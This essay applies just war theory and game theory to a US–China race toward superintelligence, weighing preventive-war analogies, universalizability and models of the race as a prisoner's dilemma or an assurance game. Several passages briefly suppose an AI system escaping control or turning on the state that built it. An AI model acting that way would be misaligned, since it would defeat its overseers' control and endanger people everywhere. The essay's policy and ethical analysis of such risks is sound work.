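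Both Walzer and McMahan assume that at most one side has a just cause. Kalmanovitz (2015), in *Aggression and the symmetrical application of International Humanitarian Law*, argues instead that in some wars both sides are justified in using force, and that in others both may have an excuse although neither is objectively justified. Because judging just causes is so uncertain and complicated, he thinks it is best to apply the same rules to everyone. If he is right that both sides are justified in some wars, neither army in those wars is in the robber's position, and McMahan's objection to treating soldiers as equals doesn't apply. But this wouldn't justify two governments that merely have an excuse. If the United States and China both race out of an honest mistake, each is doing something it ought not to do.

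It is hard to see how two enemies could both be justified if each simply denies what the other asserts. Anderson and colleagues, who wrote as cadets at West Point, construct a case from the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's argument that a war can acquire a just cause after it has begun. An unjust invasion, for instance, may leave a country so close to collapse that only the occupying troops can prevent a massacre. The defenders still have their original cause of resisting the invasion. If new countries then joined each side for these reasons, their troops could end up fighting each other without either having done wrong. The cadets leave open whether this is a genuine possibility or a sign that Moellendorf's theory needs revising.

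#### Continuing something that was wrong to start

Moellendorf's dispute with the philosopher David Rodin has a closer parallel with racing. Rodin imagines a man who dangles someone out of a window, realises this is wrong, and finds he can't pull the victim in without help. He mustn't let go, but Rodin says he is still acting wrongly while he holds on. Moellendorf disagrees, because holding on has become part of a rescue. Neither thinks the need to hold on justifies the dangling.

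Suppose that American haste drew China into a race, and that by the time Washington regrets it, China would continue even if the United States stopped. Premise 1, that the rival will race whatever we do, would have become true partly because of the United States. On Moellendorf's view, China's reaction might justify the United States in continuing, but only if the United States also looked for a way to end the race, just as the man at the window ought to shout for help while he holds on.

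Rodin also worries about how governments count deaths while a war is in progress. Suppose a government starts with a fixed number of deaths that it thinks the cause is worth. If at each review it counts only the deaths still to come, it may approve every stage and far exceed that number. Rodin calls this a "blank cheque". The same can happen with risk. In an earlier example, racing could add up to ten percentage points of extinction risk before the danger outweighed the benefit. A government that reviewed the race every year might approve another two points each time because two is well below ten. After ten years the accumulated risk would be about 18 per cent. To avoid this, the government has to apply the limit in premise 4 to the whole race, including the years it has already approved.

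### Examining one's own cause

Vitoria's excuse covers only ignorance that a person could not have overcome with reasonable effort. According to one heading in *The Second Relectio*, his lecture on war, a person who comes to doubt his title to something must examine the case carefully, even if he already holds it in peace. He may keep it if reasonable doubt remains afterwards. By this standard, the Allies had an excuse for their mistaken fear of a German bomb only as long as they kept checking whether it was justified. An American official who has never asked whether China is racing to superintelligence has no such excuse.

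Vyšný reports that Vitoria gave this duty to the ruler and to the civil and military elites, and held them responsible for mistakes. Ordinary subjects could rely on their judgement and obey, and had to refuse only if the war seemed evidently unjust. Vitoria's farmhand had no means of investigating a quarrel between kings, but a researcher at a leading AI laboratory often understands the dangers of the technology better than the minister who funds it. Such researchers therefore share the advisers' duty, at least in judging those dangers, and cannot leave that part of the decision to race to their governments and employers.

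Sincerity is not enough on any of these views. Even Gentili, the most lenient, required a plausible claim. An advocate of racing may answer the mirror argument by saying that Americans honestly believe a Chinese victory would be far worse. That belief may later excuse them if they turn out to be wrong, but it can't settle whether they should race now.

Grotius's advice to take the safer course when in doubt is harder to apply to an AI race. He could assume that staying at peace was usually safer than going to war. In a race, holding back is also dangerous if the rival then wins, and the two sides of the debate disagree about which course is safer. His other suggestions are easier to apply. Neither country has superintelligence yet, so his rule for things that neither party holds applies, and the two countries could divide it by agreeing to share the technology or its benefits. A government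 that is unsure of its cause has reason to explore such an agreement before it races.

### People who are not in the race

Racing to develop AI isn't an attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Just War Theory* reports a similar argument from critics of pre-emptive war, who say that building up weapons is not in itself aggression, just as a man who carries a gun is not yet using it. China therefore doesn't become an aggressor by developing AI quickly, and Americans can't regard it as the robber in McMahan's example. By the same reasoning, the United States isn't attacking China when it races, so it doesn't need the proof of injury that Vitoria required for war.

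Grotius and Gentili disagreed about how far fear could justify force. Gentili thought that states could strike first out of fear, and that nobody could tell another what to be afraid of. Grotius thought this abhorrent. In his 1625 book, the summary of the chapter *Defense of Person and Property* requires a danger that is "present and real". He wrote elsewhere in the book that people should rely on divine providence and *innoxia cautio*, or harmless precaution, against uncertain fears. A country that develops AI carefully to avoid falling behind is taking roughly this kind of precaution. A country that races is also protecting itself without using force, but its precaution isn't harmless, because it adds to the risk of a catastrophe that could kill people everywhere.

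Gentili's picture of war as a duel makes the problem clear. Two men fighting a duel with pistols in a crowded street may have equally good grievances, and each may have accepted the risk of being shot by the other, but this gives neither of them a right to endanger the crowd. Even if the United States and China could each justify to the other its decision to race, they would still have to justify those decisions to Nigeria, Brazil and everyone else they put at risk, including most of their own citizens.

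That is a harder task than justifying self-defence. McMahan distinguishes between harming people who have made themselves liable to it and harming innocent people as the lesser evil. If three murderers attack you, you may kill all three to save your own life. You may not kill even one bystander to save it. Most philosophers who allow anyone to harm innocent people for the sake of others require that the harm prevented be much greater than the harm done. The formula for premise 4 asked only that the expected harm prevented be larger. Suppose that it has to be *k* times larger:

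*k* × *r* × *C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

If *k* is 5, the limit on extinction risk falls from ten percentage points to two. Nobody can say exactly what *k* should be, and someone who judges actions only by their results would set it at 1. But an advocate who calls racing self-defence uses a more permissive standard than the case allows.

The advocate can reasonably reply that outsiders also stand to gain. If a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship for the whole world, American racing protects Brazilians even as it endangers them. A government may run a vaccination campaign that it knows will kill a few people, because everyone who takes part is safer on balance. If racing likewise made everyone safer on balance, there would be little reason to set *k* much above 1.

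This works only if outsiders are safer, and their interests may differ from those of Americans. The ten-point limit assumed that a Chinese victory would be half as bad as extinction, and an American might well see it that way. A Brazilian might expect to have little influence under either winner and regard the difference between them as only a tenth as bad as extinction. For him the limit is two points. If racing adds five points, the American gains and the Brazilian, who was not consulted, loses.

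The distinction between justification and excuse also affects what outsiders may do. The owner of the suitcase may take it back from a traveller who is blameless but mistaken. Similarly, if both racers merely have an excuse, other countries may obstruct them both. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to supply either side with the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the United States were justified in racing, and its racing protected the Dutch as well, that refusal would be much harder to defend.

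### The same limits for both developers

An army may not shoot its prisoners, whether or not its cause is just. The writers discussed here don't consider AI developers, but the idea that both sides face the same limits extends naturally to them. Some precautions would bind a developer even if its government were right about all five premises of the racing argument. Plausible examples are testing a system for dangerous abilities before connecting it to the internet, keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and warning other countries at once if a system escapes control. These rules mostly protect people outside the race, whose claim to protection doesn't depend on which side is right.

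A government that is sure of its cause may ask why it should accept the same limits as its rival. Vattel's answer is that if the side in the right were exempt, both sides would claim the exemption. Lawyers still give a version of this answer. Combs, in *Unequal Enforcement of the Law*, writes that countless philosophers have found it morally indefensible to give an aggressor the same rights as its victim, but that legal scholars reasonably fear that unequal rules would reduce compliance overall. Pezzano (2026), in *La actualidad de la agresión y la necesidad de discutir la aplicación*, wants lawyers to discuss different rules for cases of aggression. Whether or not such rules would work in war, they would be less useful in an AI race. Outsiders can often see which army crossed a border, but they have no comparable way to tell which of two companies training large models in their own countries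 should face the stricter rules.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as equal. *Equality of belligerents between states and armed groups* divides the principle into symmetry of application and symmetry of substance, roughly the difference between holding both sides to the rules and asking the same of both. Suppose the United States has five times as many advanced chips as China. If both countries accept the same ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, the United States gives up much of its advantage. If both instead cut their computing power by half, it stays five times ahead. Both proposals treat the countries equally in some sense, but China would clearly prefer the first and the United States the second.

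A rival might also break these limits. Modern law largely forbids a state to kill enemy civilians in retaliation for the killing of its own, because the duty to spare civilians is owed to them and their government's crimes don't cancel it. A precaution that protects Nigerians is likewise owed to Nigerians, so China's breach would not release the United States from it. An advocate of racing could object that Nigerians would be worse off if American caution let a reckless rival win. That may be true if the precaution takes a year, but it is much less plausible for a test that takes a week. Equal limits therefore don't refute the argument for racing, but its advocates must justify dropping each precaution by showing that the time saved would affect who wins.

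The history of war gives some reason to doubt that rivals would keep to the more demanding limits. The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines, with narrow exceptions, from sinking merchant ships until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety. A submarine that surfaced to arrange this gave up its main protection. In the Second World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, the British ordered their own to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak in 1940, and the United States did the same across the Pacific from the first day of its war with Japan. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but, citing British and American practice, did not base his sentence on those breaches. Two AI developers might likewise keep to a week of testing for years but abandon a six-month pause the first time one of them thought it was about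 to lose.

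## Preventive war and rules that every state could invoke

A driver at a red light at three in the morning, with no other car in sight, could usually drive through safely. Few people think the law should therefore let drivers ignore red lights whenever they believe the road is clear. Some drivers would be drunk, others would misjudge the speed of an approaching car, and sometimes two would each expect the other to stop. An act can be harmless even though a rule permitting it would do a lot of damage. Rule consequentialists think we should judge an act by whether it follows the general rules that would have the best results, rather than by the results of that act alone.

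The racing argument defends a single act, but a critic can ask what would happen if every state that feared a rival relied on it. Philosophers have studied this question most closely in the case of preventive war, whose defenders also claim that a dangerous step now will avert something worse later.

### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive attack is meant to stop an imminent enemy attack, while a preventive attack is aimed at a threat further in the future. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* treats Israel's 1967 war against Egypt as preemptive and its 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive. In 2002, the year before it invaded Iraq, the George W. Bush administration blurred the distinction by announcing that the United States would "act preemptively" even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain.

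The moral difference is mostly a matter of evidence. McMahan imagines a patient who will be temporarily paralysed in about a week, and whose enemy has written a detailed plan to kill him then. The police don't believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. The attack isn't imminent, but it is more certain than some attacks already in progress, and McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy first. Such cases are rare. Troops massing on a border are usually much better evidence of an attack than a forecast of what a government will want in ten years.

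Racing to keep China from winning is preventive in this sense, because the harm that advocates of racing fear is probably years away and depends on decisions that Chinese leaders may not have made yet.

### Luban's case against a general permission

Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) begins with the simple argument that such wars are justified because a state's security is worth defending and fighting now is better than fighting later on worse terms. He accepts that both claims are sometimes true, but he worries about a rule that would let any state go to war whenever it would gain more by striking early than by waiting until an attack was imminent.

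Such a rule would permit many wars. Luban cites Henry Kissinger's warning, before the invasion of Iraq, against making prevention a principle that every nation could use. That principle would have entitled India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the two Cold War superpowers whenever either had a military opening.

These wars would also depend on guesswork. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and few people are at their most rational when the stakes are very high. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the threat was real. An AI race has the same problem, because if the United States and China both race, nobody will know what China would have done had the United States held back.

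Most importantly, Luban argues that a rule permitting preventive war would itself turn rivals into threats. If my rival may attack me whenever its private calculations favour doing so, I have reason to fear an attack that I can't predict. That fear gives me grounds to attack first, which gives my rival grounds to fear me. Luban borrows an image from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which I may have to shoot my rival in self-defence to stop him from shooting me in self-defence. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, describes how a settled norm against using force first gives each side less reason to strike, because each is probably safe if it waits.

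Governments could also invoke the rule dishonestly, exaggerating a threat to get a war they wanted for other reasons. Luban gives this risk less weight because his other objections would apply even if every government were honest. Those objections therefore also apply to the AI race, where advocates on both sides may be sincere.

A defender of preventive war can ask how many wars are too many, since fighting early might save lives if a war is coming anyway. Luban replies that nobody can test this by experiment, and that the historical record is discouraging. States that treated war as an ordinary tool of policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century.

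In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) ran computer simulations in which pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players mostly copied their opponent's last move, while others often attacked when the opponent was about to attack. These preventive players frequently did better, and with some settings there was less destruction overall. But total destruction rose when they were mistaken in much more than about 10 per cent of cases. Dipert adds that this threshold was highly sensitive to the other numbers he chose.

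The simulations show that preventive war needn't lead to more destruction if governments can predict attacks reliably. They don't test whether governments can, because Dipert's program gave the preventive players information about their opponent's future moves, subject to an error rate that he set himself. Luban worries that real governments lack this information, and that a general permission would make them more afraid and so more likely to make mistakes.

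### The exception for rogue states

Luban nevertheless accepts a narrower rule that permits preventive war against "rogue states", which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. He counts an attack by such a state as imminent because it is nearly certain, even if nobody knows the date. Germany was such a state in 1935 and 1936. Hitler had glorified violence since the start of his career, his followers practised it openly, and he was rearming. Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War in Europe by attacking then. Luban would allow only the likely victims to attack. If Iraq had been building weapons for use against Iran or Israel, those countries might have had a case for war in 2003, but the United States would not have.

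Luban also warns against calling an attack imminent because small yearly chances combine into a large one. A rival with a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year has an 80 per cent chance of attacking within about 15 years. Luban refuses to call that attack imminent, since the low yearly figure suggests that the rival has no present intention of attacking and the total mostly reflects the chance that circumstances will change. The same mistake is possible with Premise 1, that the rival will race whatever we do. An advocate could make a Chinese race look almost certain by combining small yearly chances over two decades, but this would be no evidence that China would race now against a restrained United States.

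The exception for rogue states depends on a claim much like premise 1. Shue points out that threatening an enemy can't provoke it if it is already determined to attack. He was thinking of a type of terrorist who wants to kill Americans whatever the United States does. He knew of no government in 2005 that was equally committed to attacking the United States, and he observed that in practice a "rogue state" was any government the Bush administration called one. Calling more governments rogue states isn't a safe precaution, because a government that is wrongly labeled gains a reason to strike first.

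According to Dipert, a state would have to know that the threat is substantial, that the attack is coming and is unjust, and that waiting would seriously increase the danger. The state needs strong evidence for each of these claims and good reason to trust that evidence, such as a record of accurate reports from the same sources. Dipert thinks the evidence of a rival's hostility and military resources has to make the threat "all but certain".

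He suggests a practical check, which is whether a state can persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services. If it can't, it probably doesn't know enough. He thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland in 2003 was probably enough to pass this check, although he doubts that the case for war in Iraq met his standard overall. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction, so the approval of allies is a weak safeguard, perhaps because allies share many reports and assumptions.

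An American advocate of racing lacks this kind of evidence about China, since Rendall and colleagues found it unclear whether China is even racing now.

### What universalizability forbids

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The twentieth-century British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about all relevantly similar cases. This requirement, which philosophers call universalizability, rules out moral principles that depend on proper names, such as "the United States may race because it is the United States".

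McMahan applies the requirement to the invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration justified the war as self-defence mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had threatened the United States. Critics pointed out at the time that similar claims were true of the United States, but no one in the administration would have agreed that Iraq could therefore attack the United States. The administration had to identify a further difference between the two countries or give up the argument.

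Universalizability gives critics of racing only a limited objection. An American official who says that both the United States and China may race is consistent. So is one who says that only the United States may race because it is a democracy, provided that he would say the opposite if China were the democracy and the United States the dictatorship. An official fails the test if he approves of American racing, condemns Chinese racing and can offer no relevant difference between them. The symmetry defeats the racing argument on these grounds only if the two cases are alike in every relevant respect, and showing that requires comparing the two countries.

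A person can apply a principle consistently even when the principle is immoral. Hare admitted that a fanatical Nazi could pass his test by sincerely believing that he too should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

Whether a rule is universalizable is a different question from "What if everyone did that?" In Dipert's version of the second question, a government should describe its circumstances in general terms, suppose that every nation in those circumstances always launched a preventive war, and estimate how much conflict would follow. The rule "Every state with a feared rival may race" is universalizable because it treats like cases alike, but it might still lead to disaster if every such state acted on it. Luban's argument is about this danger, and a critic of racing can use it without claiming that the United States and China are morally alike.

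Kant combined the two ideas in a test for political principles. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains that he derived the test from universality: principles that affect other people's rights must be compatible with being made public. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he considered a small state that wants to attack a growing neighbour before the neighbour has done it any harm. If the small state announced this policy, he argued, the stronger neighbour would strike first. Advocates of a national AI race face a similar difficulty, because they can hardly persuade a democracy to pay for one without the rival finding out.

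### A rule for the better side

The obvious fix is a rule that permits only the better-governed or less aggressive of two rivals to race. The rule names no country, and it relies on a relevant difference, since a government's character affects what it would do with superintelligence. It also never permits both sides to race, because at most one can be the better one.

But in practice, each government would decide for itself whether it was the better one. McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. He concludes that governments would regularly misapply even a sound doctrine of preventive war. Suppose that in each of ten pairs of rivals, one side really is better. If the better side always knows this and the worse side admits it is worse in three of the pairs, then only one side races in those three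 pairs. In the other seven, both sides race, each believing that the rule permits it.

Domestic law handles this problem by giving the decision to a judge. Even a police officer who is sure that a house contains stolen goods must usually ask a court for a warrant. An article summarised by the Carnegie Council proposes that the United Nations Security Council should similarly have to authorise preventive force against terrorists. States would regain the right to act alone only if the Security Council proved wholly ineffective. But the United States and China can each veto the Security Council's decisions, so it could never rule against either of them.

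Defenders of the rule can reply that a principle can be true even if people abuse it. It is right to break a promise to save a life, even though some people will invent emergencies to get out of their promises. If an American victory would be far better for the world, China's mistaken use of the same rule doesn't change that.

This is a good answer to someone who says the principle is false, but adopting the principle as a public rule has consequences of its own. An American government that proclaims the right of the better side to race can foresee that China will claim the same right, and it must count the resulting danger against making the proclamation. Luban thinks the test of a moral norm is whether it would work if states mostly followed it. A rule that lets the better side race does poorly on this test, because two governments could each believe they were the better side, follow the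 rule in good faith, and end up in a race.

The United States may therefore be right to race even if no public rule should permit it, because a strict rule can forbid actions that would be right. *The "Bush Doctrine"*, a law article that defends preventive war, criticizes the United Nations Charter for trying to reduce violence between states to zero, even when force would prevent greater harm. An advocate of racing could criticize a strict rule against racing on the same grounds, and might ask for a single exception instead. But other states would treat the exception as a precedent, so the advocate would still have to account for the harm that would result if they followed it.

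Luban notes that some states will violate any norm, so there must be further norms about how to respond. The Charter bans force but allows self-defence. A ban on racing could likewise let a state respond once its rival had started, so a president who obeyed it could still act if China raced.

### Where racing differs from war

That solution requires states to know who started, and it is much harder to tell when ordinary AI development becomes racing than when an army crosses a border.

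Some objections to preventive war don't apply to racing. McMahan's main worry about justice is that a preventive war usually kills soldiers who have done nothing yet to make themselves liable to attack. He compares this to locking up a five-year-old for life because his genes make it almost certain that he will become a serial killer. Racing endangers people, but it doesn't involve attacking anyone. A government can also stop racing when it gets better evidence, but it can't undo an invasion. Both differences suggest that racing requires less certainty about the rival than Dipert demands for war.

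Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, calls preventive war "radically different" from arms races. Preventive war aims to destroy a rival's power, whereas a state that builds up its own forces still has to live with that power. As German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck treated the two differently. He refused to attack France in 1875, although his chief general estimated that waiting two years would lead to another 100,000 German deaths. He also refused to attack Russia in 1887, but Germany went on rearming.

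The contrast is less sharp when the aim of a race is a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead that might let the United States disable its rival's nuclear forces. Silverstone says preventive war promises an escape from living with a rival's power, and a country racing for that kind of lead is seeking the same escape. The rival might reasonably respond as if that country were preparing an attack.

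Luban's argument doesn't automatically extend to racing either. He counts weapons programmes among the ordinary decisions of states, and he objects to preventive war partly because it makes such decisions grounds for killing people. Because wars are terrible, he worries about a rule that permits too many of them. To borrow his argument, a critic has to show that AI races are terrible too, which depends on *r*, the probability of catastrophe that racing adds. If *r* is close to zero, letting every state race is like letting every state build warships. If each race adds a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a rule that permits five races brings the total chance to about 23 per cent.

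## How mutual fear produces a race that neither side wants

Luban feared that a general right to strike first would make rivals more afraid of each other, and so more dangerous. Scholars had already described a similar loop in arms races. A government that feels unsafe buys weapons. Its neighbour can't be sure whether they are for defence or attack, so it buys weapons too, and the first government then has more to fear than before. The German scholar John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described it at about the same time.

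Butterfield and Herz disagreed about the cause of the dilemma. Butterfield blamed fear and the capacity for evil that he thought all people share. Herz blamed the lack of any authority above states that they could call for help, which leaves each state to look after itself. On his account, kinder leaders wouldn't end the dilemma, because they would still have no such authority to protect them.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defined a security dilemma as a situation in which much of what a state does for its own safety makes other states less safe. He also worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article about his theory, explains that states with compatible goals can therefore end up competing, or even at war, even if each acts rationally. Critics who say that American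 racing would provoke Chinese racing need a mechanism of this kind, and this one can operate without either government being wicked or stupid.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Two conditions matter in Jervis's theory. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. Where defence is easier, a state can protect itself with forces too weak to conquer anyone, so its neighbour has little reason to respond. The other is whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, but a tank division can be used to defend or to invade.

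The situation is worst when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look alike. A state that only wants to keep what it has must then behave much like an aggressor, and its neighbours can't tell the difference. When defence is easier and looks different from attack, states can arm against a real threat without alarming anyone else.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. Before 1914, European strategists thought the attacker would have the advantage, which made each country's preparations more frightening to the others. They learned that they were wrong only after the war had started and their attacks had stalled in trench warfare.

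For AI, whether the first condition holds depends mostly on how much a lead is worth, and analysts disagree about that. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help an attacker to invent biological weapons, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could thwart such plans with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If Fearon is right, the country that comes second keeps its nuclear deterrent and has much less to fear. But Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to strike in a crisis.

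The second condition looks worse. From outside, a data centre training a model to design medicines looks the same as one training a model to break into foreign computers, and one model may be able to do both. Even if the United States wanted a lead only as insurance, the lead would still give it the means to dominate China, and China could not tell from satellite photographs which purpose the United States had in mind.

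Some work on AI is less threatening. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so every state has reason to share methods for keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even this kind of help isn't purely defensive, though, because a method that makes an AI system reliably obey its owner also makes it a better weapon.

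AI also adds a danger that the classic theory leaves out: a superintelligence, unlike a battleship, could turn on the state that built it. Both sides in a race to superintelligence have to worry about this as well as about how their rival will respond. If this shared danger is large enough, it changes what each side should do.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each side values its own lead at 100, a balance between the two at 60, the rival's lead at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Each side chooses to race or hold back without seeing the other's choice.

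If both sides hold back, they get a balance with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.98 × 60, or 58.8, to each. A side that races alone gets the lead unless a catastrophe happens first. If both race, each is equally likely to win (worth 100) or lose (worth 20), so racing is worth 60 on average before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. The table shows what each choice is worth under three assumptions about that risk.

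| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if one side races | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe if both race | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Value of racing alone | 85 | 55 | 40 |
| Value of holding back together | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Value of racing together | 42 | 18 | 6 |
| Value of holding back alone | 17 | 11 | 8 |

Case 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 85 and holding back is worth 58.8. If the rival races, racing is worth 42 and holding back is worth 17. Each side therefore races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 42 when they could have had 58.8 by both holding back.

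In Case 2, racing alone is worth only 55, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing is then worth 18 and holding back only 11. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the others to leave should chase a hare instead.

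If a side believes the rival will hold back with probability *h*, restraint is worth 58.8*h* + 11(1 − *h*) to it, and racing is worth 55*h* + 18(1 − *h*). Restraint is better when *h* is above about 65 per cent. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore still end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to hold back.

In Case 3, restraint is better whatever the rival does. If the rival races, restraint is worth 8 and racing is worth 6. A rival's victory is bad, but a second racer makes it much less likely that anyone will survive to win.

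The rivals and their values are the same in all three cases. Only the risk differs, and that is enough to turn a race that both sides have to join into one that neither should enter. Two officials who agree about China and about the value of an American lead can therefore disagree about racing simply because one thinks the technology is more dangerous.

"Mutual fear" accurately describes only Case 2, where fear is the only reason either side races. In Case 1, fear makes racing more urgent, but a government would race even if it trusted its rival completely, because it would rather lead than have a balance. Premise 1 of the racing argument, that the rival will race whatever we do, is therefore true of both sides in Case 1 and false of both in Case 2. In Case 3, the argument fails even if the rival is certain to race, because racing adds more danger than it averts.

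These values measure each side's own interests, so the example helps to predict what governments will do, not to justify it.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when racing alone is no longer worth more than mutual restraint. In the example, that happens when a lone racer runs a risk of about 41 per cent, since 100 × 0.59 is about 58.8. This calculation doesn't include the value of the rival's lead, so even a strong dread of losing gives a side no reason to race against a rival that is certain to hold back.

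Fear of losing matters when a side is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose each side regards the rival's lead as no better than a catastrophe, so that it is worth 0 instead of 20. In Case 2, a side would then have to be about 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same, up from 65 per cent. In Case 3, holding back would no longer be the better response to a rival that races, because racing offers a 10 per cent chance of surviving with even odds of victory, which is worth more than 0. The same reasoning applies at any risk of catastrophe short of certainty.

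*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, gets the same result from a simpler model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either gains the prize or loses control and causes doom. The game becomes an assurance game when the chance of doom exceeds P / (P + D), where P is the value of the prize and D is the harm from doom. This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

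The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". His figure is roughly right only for people who think that winning is about as good as extinction is bad. The post argues that most people should consider extinction much worse than winning is good, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more. It concludes that, by those estimates, the two sides are already in an assurance game.

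The post's argument is a little too simple. A commenter pointed out that the gain from winning could far outweigh the loss from extinction for someone who hopes to spread their values through the universe, or who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. That person would tolerate a much higher risk before giving up the race. The post also assumes that a world without superintelligence would stay the same, whereas a government might think that its position in that world was slowly getting worse. Such a government would gain more by racing, so it would take a greater danger to deter it.

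The cases so far assume that both sides estimate the danger in the same way, but they might not. Suppose Washington believes the figures in Case 1 and Beijing believes those in Case 2. Washington races whatever it expects Beijing to do. Beijing would have preferred mutual restraint, but it races because it expects Washington to. An American observer would probably conclude that China had always meant to race. If Beijing instead believed the figures in Case 3, it would hold back and lose. A government that takes the danger lightly can therefore either cause a more cautious one to race or beat it.

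Both governments can also be wrong about the risks. If both believed they were in Case 1 when they were really in Case 3, each would enter the race expecting an outcome worth 42 but face one worth 6.

### What the published models add

The example takes a racer's carelessness as given, but the first formal model of an AI race was built to explain it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams that differ in skill. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety level, builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The model also includes a level of "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

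More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' skills. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose skills can differ by as much as their safety levels can, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, and 67 per cent if both teams know both. With half the enmity, the figures are zero and 42 per cent. A team that knows its rival is just behind will cut safety to stay ahead, though a team that knows it has a long lead has no need to.

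This result gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a wide lead would leave room for caution. But the teams in the model get their skill by chance before the race begins, so the result doesn't show that a country can create such a lead by racing. If the rival speeds up just as much, the lead stays the same and both sides take more risk. The model also doesn't let any team decline to build AI, so it can't show whether anyone should decline.

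Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, added that choice, or something close to it. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets a payoff *A* and the other a smaller payoff *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has some chance, *x*, of finishing first, but less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

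(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is 24 if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from the danger is less than 24, and in what the report calls a coordination game, here structured as an assurance game, if the loss is greater.

Nothing in this model corresponds to Case 3. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once the rival has accelerated, a country can join in without adding to the danger, and it will always want to, however terrible the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. Whether it does is one of the main questions that advocates and critics of racing ought to debate. A second racer could leave the leader less time for safety tests, and it adds another system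 that might escape. But if the first racer was going to skip every precaution anyway, the second may add little risk.

The report also considers a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive, so careful development has time to bring benefits before then. Suppose a country would gain 10 points by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives, even after allowing for the danger, and that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, restraint is stable as long as it yields about 1.1 points more than accelerating alone in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, restraint has to yield 10 points more. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems far away, but governments are also least likely to think they need an agreement then.

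If two countries can change pace over time, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat helps to sustain restraint, provided they can detect cheating and nobody knows which round will be the last. If they did know, each would plan to cheat in the last round regardless of what the other had done. The threat would then fail to deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

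Some analysts expect the danger to be large enough for cooperation. The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these assumptions make the contest a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

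#### When one side is ahead

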